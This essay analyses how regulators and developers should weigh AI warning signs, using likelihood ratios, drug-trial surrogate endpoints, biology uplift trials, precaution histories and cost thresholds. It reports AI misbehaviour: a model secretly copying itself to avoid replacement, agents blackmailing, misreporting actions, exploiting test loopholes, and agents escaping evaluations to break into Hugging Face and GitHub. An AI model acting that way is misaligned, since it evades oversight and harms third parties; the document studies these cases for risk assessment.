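### Whether the behaviour appears outside the test

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and what they do in the world. It found that reliable pre-release testing had become harder since the previous report, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. It also describes models' abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Success at one task is therefore a poor guide even to tasks that look easier.

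The gap is probably widest for tests that only ask a model what it would do. In one question from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, the model is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. A right answer is very weak evidence of anything. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such tests cannot measure the safety of agents, which are models connected to software (a scaffold) that lets them use tools and act over many steps.

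They illustrate this with a model that learns it is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would explain the situation in a few sentences, mention that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent working at a company might instead find the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out that the email mattered or list possible responses. The agent would have to make its own plan from many small actions, most of which would look innocent.

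Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when acting as agents, without any trick to bypass their safety training. Scaffolds also change abilities; in one experiment, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open. Some of the evidence also has problems, since one of their examples is the blackmail experiment, in which agents resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

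Their argument applies to alarming answers as well as reassuring ones. If a model writes that it would copy itself to avoid replacement, that is weak evidence that an agent built on it would do so, and a poor basis for a burdensome restriction. Testing the agent itself is better, but no developer can test every scaffold that customers will build. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it.

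### How much a finding changes the probability of harm

Even a precursor that appears in real use may be about as common in safe models as in dangerous ones. Its value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the model is dangerous than if it is not.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 1% of models would cause some serious harm if nobody restricted them. A test finds a precursor in 80% of these dangerous models and in 20% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

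| | Precursor | No precursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,060 models with the precursor, 80 are dangerous, so the probability that such a model is dangerous is about 3.9%. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The same answer comes from a general rule:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

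The odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 99. Finding the precursor raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of about 3.9%. If the model lacks the precursor, the probability falls to about 0.25%.

This test is fairly informative, but about 96% of the models that show the precursor are safe. Restricting them could still be justified if a 3.9% chance of a terrible outcome is too high. But someone who hears that 80% of dangerous models show a trait could easily conclude that a model with the trait has an 80% chance of being dangerous, which is about 20 times too high.

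When the link is unvalidated, nobody knows the likelihood ratio. If the precursor is equally common in safe and dangerous models, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. If the ratio is 10, the probability rises to about 9.2%. The ratio could be below 1 if the most dangerous models were the best at hiding the behaviour from testers. The starting probability is also uncertain and matters just as much. If it were 10% instead of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability of harm to about 31%.

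People who argue from a precursor often explain why a dangerous model would show it but neglect how many safe models would show it too. Control conditions, like the dessert experiment, help estimate that number. If ordinary models waver whenever their instructions conflict, then many safe models will resist shutdown in a shutdown test with conflicting instructions, and the ratio will be close to 1.

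The same arithmetic applies to a "but for" skill, such as a burglar's hand-eye coordination. Suppose every dangerous model has some skill, and so do 90% of safe models. Finding the skill raises the probability of harm only from 1% to 1.1%. If the test never misses the skill, not finding it lowers the probability to zero. The test therefore gives good reason to release models without the skill but very little reason to restrict the rest.

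A decision-maker with several worrying results should be careful about combining them. If two tests each have a likelihood ratio of 4 and are independent among both safe and dangerous models, the combined ratio is 16, and the probability rises from 3.9% after the first test to about 14% after the second. If both tests detect the same underlying trait, the second result adds nothing and the probability stays at 3.9%. A developer's report that lists five kinds of deceptive behaviour may therefore contain five independent pieces of evidence or only one.

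Researchers can sometimes estimate parts of the link between a precursor and harm without waiting for the harm. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, an assessment of American nuclear power stations, broke a possible disaster into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways of doing this for AI, including Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each event changes the probability of others. Researchers can use such a network to revise the estimate after each new benchmark result, adversarial test or incident.

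For example, one study could measure whether a model helps novices with the laboratory work for a biological attack, and another whether it helps them obtain materials. Neither study would need to involve an attack. However, the nuclear method assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues also note that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts, who would have to fill in the steps that nobody has measured. The resulting probability can look precise but depend mostly on a few guesses. It is still better than an overall hunch, because critics can see which guess they disagree with.

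### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Doctors have long used early measurements, called surrogate endpoints, to judge treatments. These often stand in for the outcome patients care about when waiting for it would take too long. For example, a drug trial might measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

The best-known failure involves heart rhythm. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and a chamber may then contract too early. These extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal within minutes without treatment. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts why it seemed obvious that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Several drugs suppressed them very well.

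The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea in people who had survived a heart attack. Its investigators first checked that a drug reduced each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* lists the drugs as encainide, flecainide and moricizine. In 1991 the investigators reported that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs had more than doubled the death rate in these patients, even though they had improved the surrogate.

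A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, followed the same pattern. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, the researchers found severe rhythm disturbances in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still examine, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia, which was true of the surrogate. Part of the problem is that they could measure heartbeats only in surviving patients.

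The surrogate's failure is a weaker reason to distrust precursors in AI models, because the doctors used their surrogate to permit a treatment, while a precursor is used to restrict a model. When the surrogate failed, patients took a drug that killed some of them. If a precursor turns out not to predict harm, people lose the benefits of a safe model. That loss can be serious, but someone can correct the mistake later by lifting the restriction.

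Patients who had many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the trial didn't show otherwise. The doctors' mistake was to assume that removing the extra beats would remove the danger. A decision-maker who restricts a model needs only the prediction, so a precursor can be useful even if it doesn't cause the harm.

The trial is much more worrying for a developer who trains a model until the precursor disappears and then releases it. Suppose OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra until it no longer misreported its actions in tests. The improved score would be like the suppressed heartbeats, since the training might have fixed the underlying problem or only its visible sign. The same goes for anyone who treats a clean test as proof that a model is safe to release. The lesson from medicine therefore applies most directly to decisions to allow a release. Drug regulators who approve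 a treatment based on a surrogate often require later trials to confirm the benefit.

Money may also have played a part. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Bennett Holman considers the episode a case of massive sponsorship bias by the pharmaceutical industry. If he is right, doctors were confident in the surrogate partly because the industry gained from that confidence. A decision-maker can ask whether confidence in a precursor also depends on who gains from it.

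### Whether the model adds to existing tools

A model may help with something dangerous but add little if the people who would misuse it could manage without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", the ratio of what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with ordinary tools such as search engines. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. They recommend comparing people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Most adversarial testing makes no such comparison. It ends when the model produces something harmful, without showing whether a person could have used the material or found it elsewhere.

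*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence of this kind for biology. It bears on the worry about biological weapons that led developers to add safeguards to several models in 2025. Leading models were already outperforming experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. That summer, Hong and colleagues examined whether this ability carried over to people working at a laboratory bench.

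Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instructions for the tasks and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

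Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

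The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Limited skill with AI may also have held participants back, as two-fifths of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

The trial's result is good evidence that high benchmark scores exaggerated how much these models could help a novice in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that the models added no risk, so it does not prove that the 2025 safeguards were unnecessary. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up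 a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and the trial did not test how much AI helps people with training. The newest model tested is now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should design trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should then have to show that any remaining effect is too small to worry about. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect worth detecting. The pooled estimate probably rules out a fivefold uplift for a typical task, but a doubling remains quite possible. Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people would try to cause harm and how many would succeed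 without the model. If one successful person could cause the harm, even a modest increase might be unacceptable.

Uplift trials also rely on stand-in tasks, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers first show that results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks, and only then extend them to the dangerous one. They would also like to forecast the uplift of new models from benchmark scores, using past trials to learn the relationship. That would come close to validating benchmarks as a precursor of uplift, but it would take many trials, each of which can last months. Meanwhile, the baseline of existing tools keeps changing. Once it includes comparable models that are freely available, restricting one more model prevents less harm.

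### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

The evidence from questionnaires and the laboratory suggests caution about extending test results to the world. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that test results do extend to the world, at least for hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, during its evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was not known for carelessness, and in July Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) had praised its "world-leading credibility".

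These incidents make it hard to argue that agents succeed at hacking only in simulations, where the targets are artificial and nobody is really defending them. They also support the concern about propensity, because agents went beyond the systems they had permission to use. Critics say that researchers who study scheming design scenarios that lead models to the bad behaviour they then report. That criticism has less force here, since the targets were real organisations that had no part in the test.

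The incidents are far less informative about the likelihood ratio, because they involve only models that caused harm and the ratio also depends on models that didn't. Suppose every model involved had scored highly on earlier hacking tests. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1 if 90% of the comparable models that caused no incident had also scored highly, but 5 if 20% had. Even a thorough report of what went wrong can't show which of these is the case.

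Both incidents also happened during tests, so they don't show how released models behave, and the damage was limited. A break-in at a software company is a real harm, but for someone worried about a catastrophe it is another precursor whose link to the catastrophe is still unvalidated.

Incidents in which a model goes out of bounds during an evaluation give researchers some actual outcomes to compare with earlier test results. Developers and government testers could list every model that went through a similar evaluation, including those that stayed within bounds, and check whether they could have used earlier results to tell the two groups apart. The first estimates would be rough because there would be few cases and models from the same developer would resemble each other. Testers would have to keep and share records of the evaluations in which nothing happened to make even these rough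 estimates.

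## Counting the costs of false alarms and missed harms

Whether to restrict a model depends on both how likely it is to cause harm and how bad a false alarm or a missed harm would be. A 4% chance might therefore be intolerable for one harm and acceptable for another.

Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real effects, because they don't want to announce an effect that isn't there. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, thinks this habit suits pure science, where nobody's welfare depends on the answer, but treats research that affects welfare as a different case. Decisions about AI models affect welfare, but that alone doesn't tell us which mistake is worse, since false alarms and missed harms can both hurt people.

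### What belongs on each side

When a false alarm leads to a restriction, users and the people they serve lose whatever the model would have done for them. Adding the developer's lost sales to the full value of what customers lose would count some of the loss twice. If a customer pays $20 for something worth $50 to her, losing it costs her $30 and costs the developer $20, less whatever the developer saves by not running the model.

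When a model is restricted, security teams lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software. How much this helps attackers depends mostly on whether they have a comparable model.

Some users will switch to a different model. They will lose fewer of the benefits, but their switching also reduces the protection the restriction provides, particularly if the substitute has weaker safeguards. Anyone who accounts for switching when estimating the lost benefits should also account for it when estimating the protection.

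A false alarm can also distort later decisions. People who have seen one may pay less attention to the next warning. A government that has restricted one model on weak evidence will find it easier to do so again, perhaps for a worse reason, and developers may test less thoroughly if they could lose a product over a worrying result. Leaving these effects out because they are hard to estimate amounts to assuming they are zero.

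The seriousness of a missed harm depends on how badly it hurts each victim, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can repair the damage. Thousands of organisations may run the same model at once, so one fault can do damage in many places. When weighing a restriction, a decision-maker should count only the damage it would prevent, leaving out whatever would have happened anyway with existing tools and whatever the restriction would have failed to stop.

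Irreversibility matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, run it unsupervised and retrain it to drop its safeguards. The developer can't recall those copies, so any harm can continue after everyone agrees the release was a mistake.

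### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections of case studies, mostly about hazards that governments were slow to control. The first, published in 2001, had 14 cases, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second has 20, including leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan (IISD, 2013). One of the 2001 cases is asbestos. A British factory inspector reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last kind in use until 1999.

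These histories are good evidence that missed harms can be enormous and that governments can ignore warnings for decades. They are much weaker evidence about how often a warning is right, because nobody can work out from a collection of warnings that came true how many others did not. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, that every case in the first volume was a missed harm. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

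### The search for false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a regulatory false alarm. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four publications.

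They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose it. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they used. They looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national reviews, and then at individual studies. The verdicts were:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
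|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. The way they selected cases doesn't support that comparison, because their review started from complaints about regulation and would miss any false alarm that nobody wrote about. A sound comparison would require choosing a set of warnings without knowing how they turned out, then counting both kinds of mistake. The review does support the narrower conclusion that people who complain of a false alarm are often wrong. Critics of regulation supplied most of the cases,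 and presumably chose ones they thought were strong, yet about a third turned out to be real risks.

The low count also depends on who bears the burden of proof. The review's definition of a false alarm excludes cases with inconclusive evidence. Counting only false alarms and real risks, 4 of 32 cases were false alarms, or 12.5%. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless and regulators had acted in each, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56%.

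Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the team was too quick to call risks real. He gives examples in which they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He argues that a reviewer using such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that few are genuine false alarms.

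The definition also leaves out restrictions that companies impose on themselves, which are common in AI. The review lists Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, as a case in which regulators never acted. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 while facing lawsuits over birth defects. Later research did not support the claims, and a drug with the same ingredients returned to the American market in 2013. Women went without it for 30 years, much as they would have if the government had ordered the withdrawal.

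Saccharin is the closest of the four accepted cases to a precursor in an AI model, because the test result was real but did not predict harm in humans. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it doesn't do so in humans. Hansen and Tickner defend the label as reasonable at the time, and it was a light restriction, since people could still buy the product.

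The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme was a much more expensive mistake. That January, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The programme cost more than $100 million, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation.

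### What precaution has cost

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the value of drugs that never reached patients, a cost that no list of false alarms would include. American law already required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 Congress also made them prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman compared the benefits lost because of this rule with the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs.

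Peltzman modeled how many new drugs companies introduced each year before 1962, then used the model to predict how many they would have introduced without the new law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), the model predicted about 41 a year, close to the earlier average of 40, but companies introduced only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients beyond their price. He found that this loss greatly exceeded the savings, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, put the net cost at $300–400 million a year.

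The estimate depends on nothing else having changed after 1962. But the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, would probably have made companies more cautious even without a new law. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain during the 1960s. Peltzman also valued drugs by what people would pay for them, which is a good measure of benefit only if people know whether the drugs work. Congress had passed the law partly because it doubted that people knew this.

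Even if the true loss was half as large as Peltzman estimated, it would still be serious, and Hansen and colleagues had no way to detect it. Their method only works for a named product that later evidence shows was harmless, so it can't count drugs that nobody developed. A rule requiring developers to prove every AI model safe could cause the same kind of hidden loss. The comparison is weaker for a short restriction on a single model that already exists.

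Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 provides more direct evidence that precaution can cause deaths. By May 2012 Japan had taken all its nuclear reactors out of service. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose, and people used less electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the higher prices led to about 1,280 or more additional deaths during very cold weather between 2011 and 2014, in cities with 28% of Japan's population. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

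That comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. The accident had already happened, so closing other reactors could only prevent deaths from future accidents, and nobody knows how many deaths those would have caused. A later version of the abstract leaves the comparison out.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studies the government's campaigns to reduce electricity use during the shortage. Officials set regional reduction targets of up to 15% and asked households to use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C. By comparing regions and years with different targets, the paper estimates that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, mainly in hot weather. Higher prices explained only about 10–30% of the fall in electricity use.

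The two teams agree that saving electricity caused deaths but disagree about how. Neidell and colleagues found that prices had an effect in winter but not in summer, while He and Tanaka attribute most of the deaths to people following official advice in hot weather. If He and Tanaka are right, a different response to the shortage might have saved many lives even with the reactors closed. The harm from a restriction therefore depends partly on what the government tells people to do instead.

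Missed harms should also worry people who mainly fear excessive restriction, because the restrictions that follow can be much broader than most people would have accepted beforehand. Japan's government first closed reactors in areas at high risk of earthquakes, then suspended those in low-risk areas as public concern grew.

### Sunstein's objection and the catastrophe reply

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, but seems to give guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others. A nuclear accident is vivid and has an obvious cause, while deaths from heat are scattered and look natural. Officials may therefore close reactors as a precaution without noticing that the principle also counts against closing them.

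Hansen and Tickner treat trade-offs between risks as a separate problem from over-regulation. Their example is nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators considered a ban in the 1970s but instead limited the amount of nitrite and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its former level, with no loss of protection against botulism. The regulators avoided the trade-off, but they found this solution only because they took into account the botulism that a ban might cause. A new risk created by a restriction counts against it, whether the risk is classed as a trade-off or as over-regulation.

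Some defenders of precaution reply by limiting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under conditions he takes from John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
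3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

Sunstein accepts a principle for catastrophes too, provided that officials also count the catastrophes that precautions might cause.

This reply works when only one option could lead to disaster. It is fairly easy to justify withholding a model that writes advertisements but might also help someone build a biological weapon. Gardiner's second condition is harder to apply to a model that could also speed up vaccine research, since few people would call those gains unimportant. Much of the disagreement about precaution in AI is probably about this condition, because people who expect enormous benefits from AI think delay could itself be a disaster.

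### Keeping the choice open

Another argument for restriction doesn't depend on catastrophe. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that decision-makers who expect to learn more should give extra weight to choices they can reverse. If a company floods a valley for a dam and later evidence shows that the valley was worth more than the electricity, nobody can restore it, whereas a company that waits can still build the dam later. The value of being able to act on what one learns is called option value.

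Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. Publishing the weights would bring benefits of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. Waiting six months for more tests would reduce the benefits to 90.

| Decision | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +100 | −1,000 | +45 |
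| Wait; tests settle the question | +90 | 0 | +85.5 |
| Wait; tests show nothing; publish | +90 | −1,000 | +35.5 |
| Host the model; withdraw it if harm appears | +100 | −100 | +90 |

Publishing now looks worthwhile, with an average result of +45, but waiting is almost twice as good if the tests settle the question. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer loses six months of benefits. A delay therefore has option value only if someone uses it to collect evidence that could change the decision.

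The best choice in this example is a hosted release, which the developer can withdraw. Option value is a reason to keep the choice open, which may mean a restriction or a cautious release. A hosted release also lets the developer see how people actually use the model, which a delay doesn't. However, the example assumes that the developer would notice the harm early and stop most of it. If one user could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed, the loss would be the same as from publishing the weights, and the average result of hosting would be only +45.

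In 1976 a member of the vaccine committee proposed a similar approach to swine flu, making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought too many people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic doctors had administered only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

People also tend to describe restrictions as more reversible than they are. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after problems appeared in animal studies. The agency didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983, although scientific reviewers now consider irradiated food safe to eat. Officials have a reason to delay lifting a restriction, because the public will blame them if they lift it and someone gets hurt, but will rarely notice the benefits lost by keeping it.

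Even a restriction that ends on time can do permanent harm, because a patient who dies while a useful model is unavailable doesn't benefit from its later release. If each six months of delay adds another 10 to the losses in the example above, waiting more than a little over two and a half years is worse than publishing immediately, even if the tests eventually settle the question. Option value is a strong argument for a short delay before publishing weights, especially when tests are under way, but a much weaker one for an indefinite ban.

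### Recording the costs as ranges

To record these costs, a decision-maker can choose a particular restriction and its length, then give each cost a low and a high estimate. The range should be wide enough that the true value would fall outside it only about one time in ten. A single best guess would hide the uncertainty that people most need to debate.

Suppose a government is considering withdrawing a hosted model for 90 days because the model might help hackers. If about 100,000 people use it at work and each would lose $5 to $40 a day without it, they would lose $45 million to $360 million in total. All of these figures are invented.

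| Entry | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits to users | 45 | 360 |
| Extra break-ins because defenders lack the model | 5 | 150 |
| Harm from users moving to less guarded models | 0 | 100 |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | **50** | **610** |
| Ordinary break-ins using the model | 10 | 500 |
| An attack that spreads through widely used software | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| **Cost of a missed harm** | **1,010** | **50,500** |
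| Harm prevented, if withdrawal stops 10–80% of it | 101 | 40,400 |

The totals exaggerate the uncertainty a little, because the entries are unlikely to all be at their highest or lowest values at once. They also can't settle the decision until each side is weighted by its probability. The $40 billion applies only if the model is dangerous, and most models that show a precursor may be safe.

Changing one entry at a time from its high figure to its low figure shows which entries matter most. Using the low figure for lost benefits cuts the cost of a false alarm from $610 million to $295 million, a larger drop than any other entry in that cost produces. Using the low figure for the size of the spreading attack cuts the harm prevented from about $40 billion to $1.2 billion. Assuming instead that withdrawal stops only 10% of the harm cuts the harm prevented to about $5 billion.

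In real cases, the damage from a false alarm usually depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts and how good the substitutes are, as with the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The damage from a missed harm usually depends mostly on the worst plausible outcome and how much of it the restriction would prevent. A government with little time should concentrate on estimating these four factors.

Costs that nobody can estimate in dollars, such as setting a precedent for looser use of power, still belong in the record. The decision-maker can ask how large such a cost would have to be to change the decision. If $10 million would be enough, the case for restriction is weak, but if it would take $10 billion, the precedent probably doesn't matter.

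If a harm could kill most of humanity, that loss is so much larger than the others that better estimates of the benefits lost to a restriction hardly help. The decision then depends on how probable the harm is and whether the restriction would prevent it. For fraud or routine hacking, the lost benefits can easily be the largest loss, and a long restriction may do more harm than it prevents even if the warning is right.

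## Setting the probability at which to restrict

Restricting a model causes some loss whether or not the model is dangerous, but prevents harm only if it is. A decision-maker who has estimated both the loss and the harm prevented still needs to know the action threshold, which is the minimum probability of harm at which the restriction is justified.

### Deriving the action threshold

Suppose that a restriction costs *c* and would prevent a share *e* of some harm *H*. If the harm has a probability *p* without the restriction, the restriction prevents *p* × *e* × *H* on average. This exceeds the cost when

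*p* > *c* / (*eH*)

For example, a restriction that costs 5 units and would halve a harm of 200 units is worth imposing if the harm is more than 5% likely.

It's easy to overstate *H* by forgetting what existing tools already make possible, and *e* by forgetting that some users will switch to another model. Overstating either makes the threshold too low.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and owe much of it to Pauker and Kassirer's *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). They usually write the threshold in terms of the two possible mistakes:

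threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed harm)

The two formulas agree if the loss from a missed harm means the net benefit forgone by not restricting. The loss from a false alarm is *c*. Restricting a dangerous model would have prevented *eH* but still lost *c*, so the loss from failing to restrict it is *eH* − *c*. The two losses add up to *eH*, and dividing *c* by that sum gives *c*/(*eH*) again. Counting all of *H* as the loss from a missed harm would be a mistake, because the restriction would have prevented only part of it. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) made a similar correction for medical treatments that sometimes fail.

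The action threshold is the right standard of proof for someone who wants to minimize average harm. "More likely than not" is correct only if the two possible mistakes, a false alarm and a missed harm, are equally bad. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91% for conviction. If a missed harm is 35 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is only 2.8%. A government can therefore restrict a model that is probably safe without adopting a special precautionary principle.

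The formula can also rule out a restriction completely. If withdrawing a model would cause a loss of 10 and prevent a fifth of a harm of 40, the threshold is 125%, so even certainty that the model was dangerous wouldn't justify withdrawing it.

The formula gives equal losses equal weight, no matter who bears them. Someone who thinks a government owes a special justification to the people whose freedom it limits will want a higher threshold for a government order than for a developer's decision about its own model.

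### Choosing between restrictions

In the earlier invented example, the probability that a model was dangerous was 1% if the precursor carried no information, 3.9% if its likelihood ratio was 4, and 9.2% if the ratio was 10. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm of 400. A government can suspend the model, which costs 10 and prevents 90% of the harm, or limit it to staged access, which costs 2 and prevents 60%.

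The threshold probability is 10/360, or 2.8%, for suspension and 2/240, or 0.8%, for staged access. These figures compare each restriction with doing nothing. Compared with staged access, suspension costs 8 more and prevents another 30% of the harm, or 120, so it is better only if the probability exceeds 8/120, or 6.7%.

The average total loss, including the cost of the restriction and any harm it fails to prevent, is:

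| Probability of harm | Leave alone | Staged access | Suspend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 10.4 | Staged access |
| 3.9% | 15.6 | 8.2 | 11.6 | Staged access |
| 9.2% | 36.8 | 16.7 | 13.7 | Suspend |

At a probability of 3.9%, a government would be right that suspending the model is better than leaving it alone, but suspending it would still be a mistake because staged access would be better than either. The argument over whether the precursor predicts harm is therefore mostly about how severe the restriction should be.

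Staged access is the best choice even when the precursor is uninformative and the chance of danger is 1%. But that would justify staged access for every new model, including those without the precursor. If the likelihood ratio is 4, a model without the precursor has only a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, and the government should not restrict it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much harm a real capability would cause under different kinds of access. For each type of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and by the damage from a successful attack. They did this with and without AI, then added up the differences. They estimated that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year.

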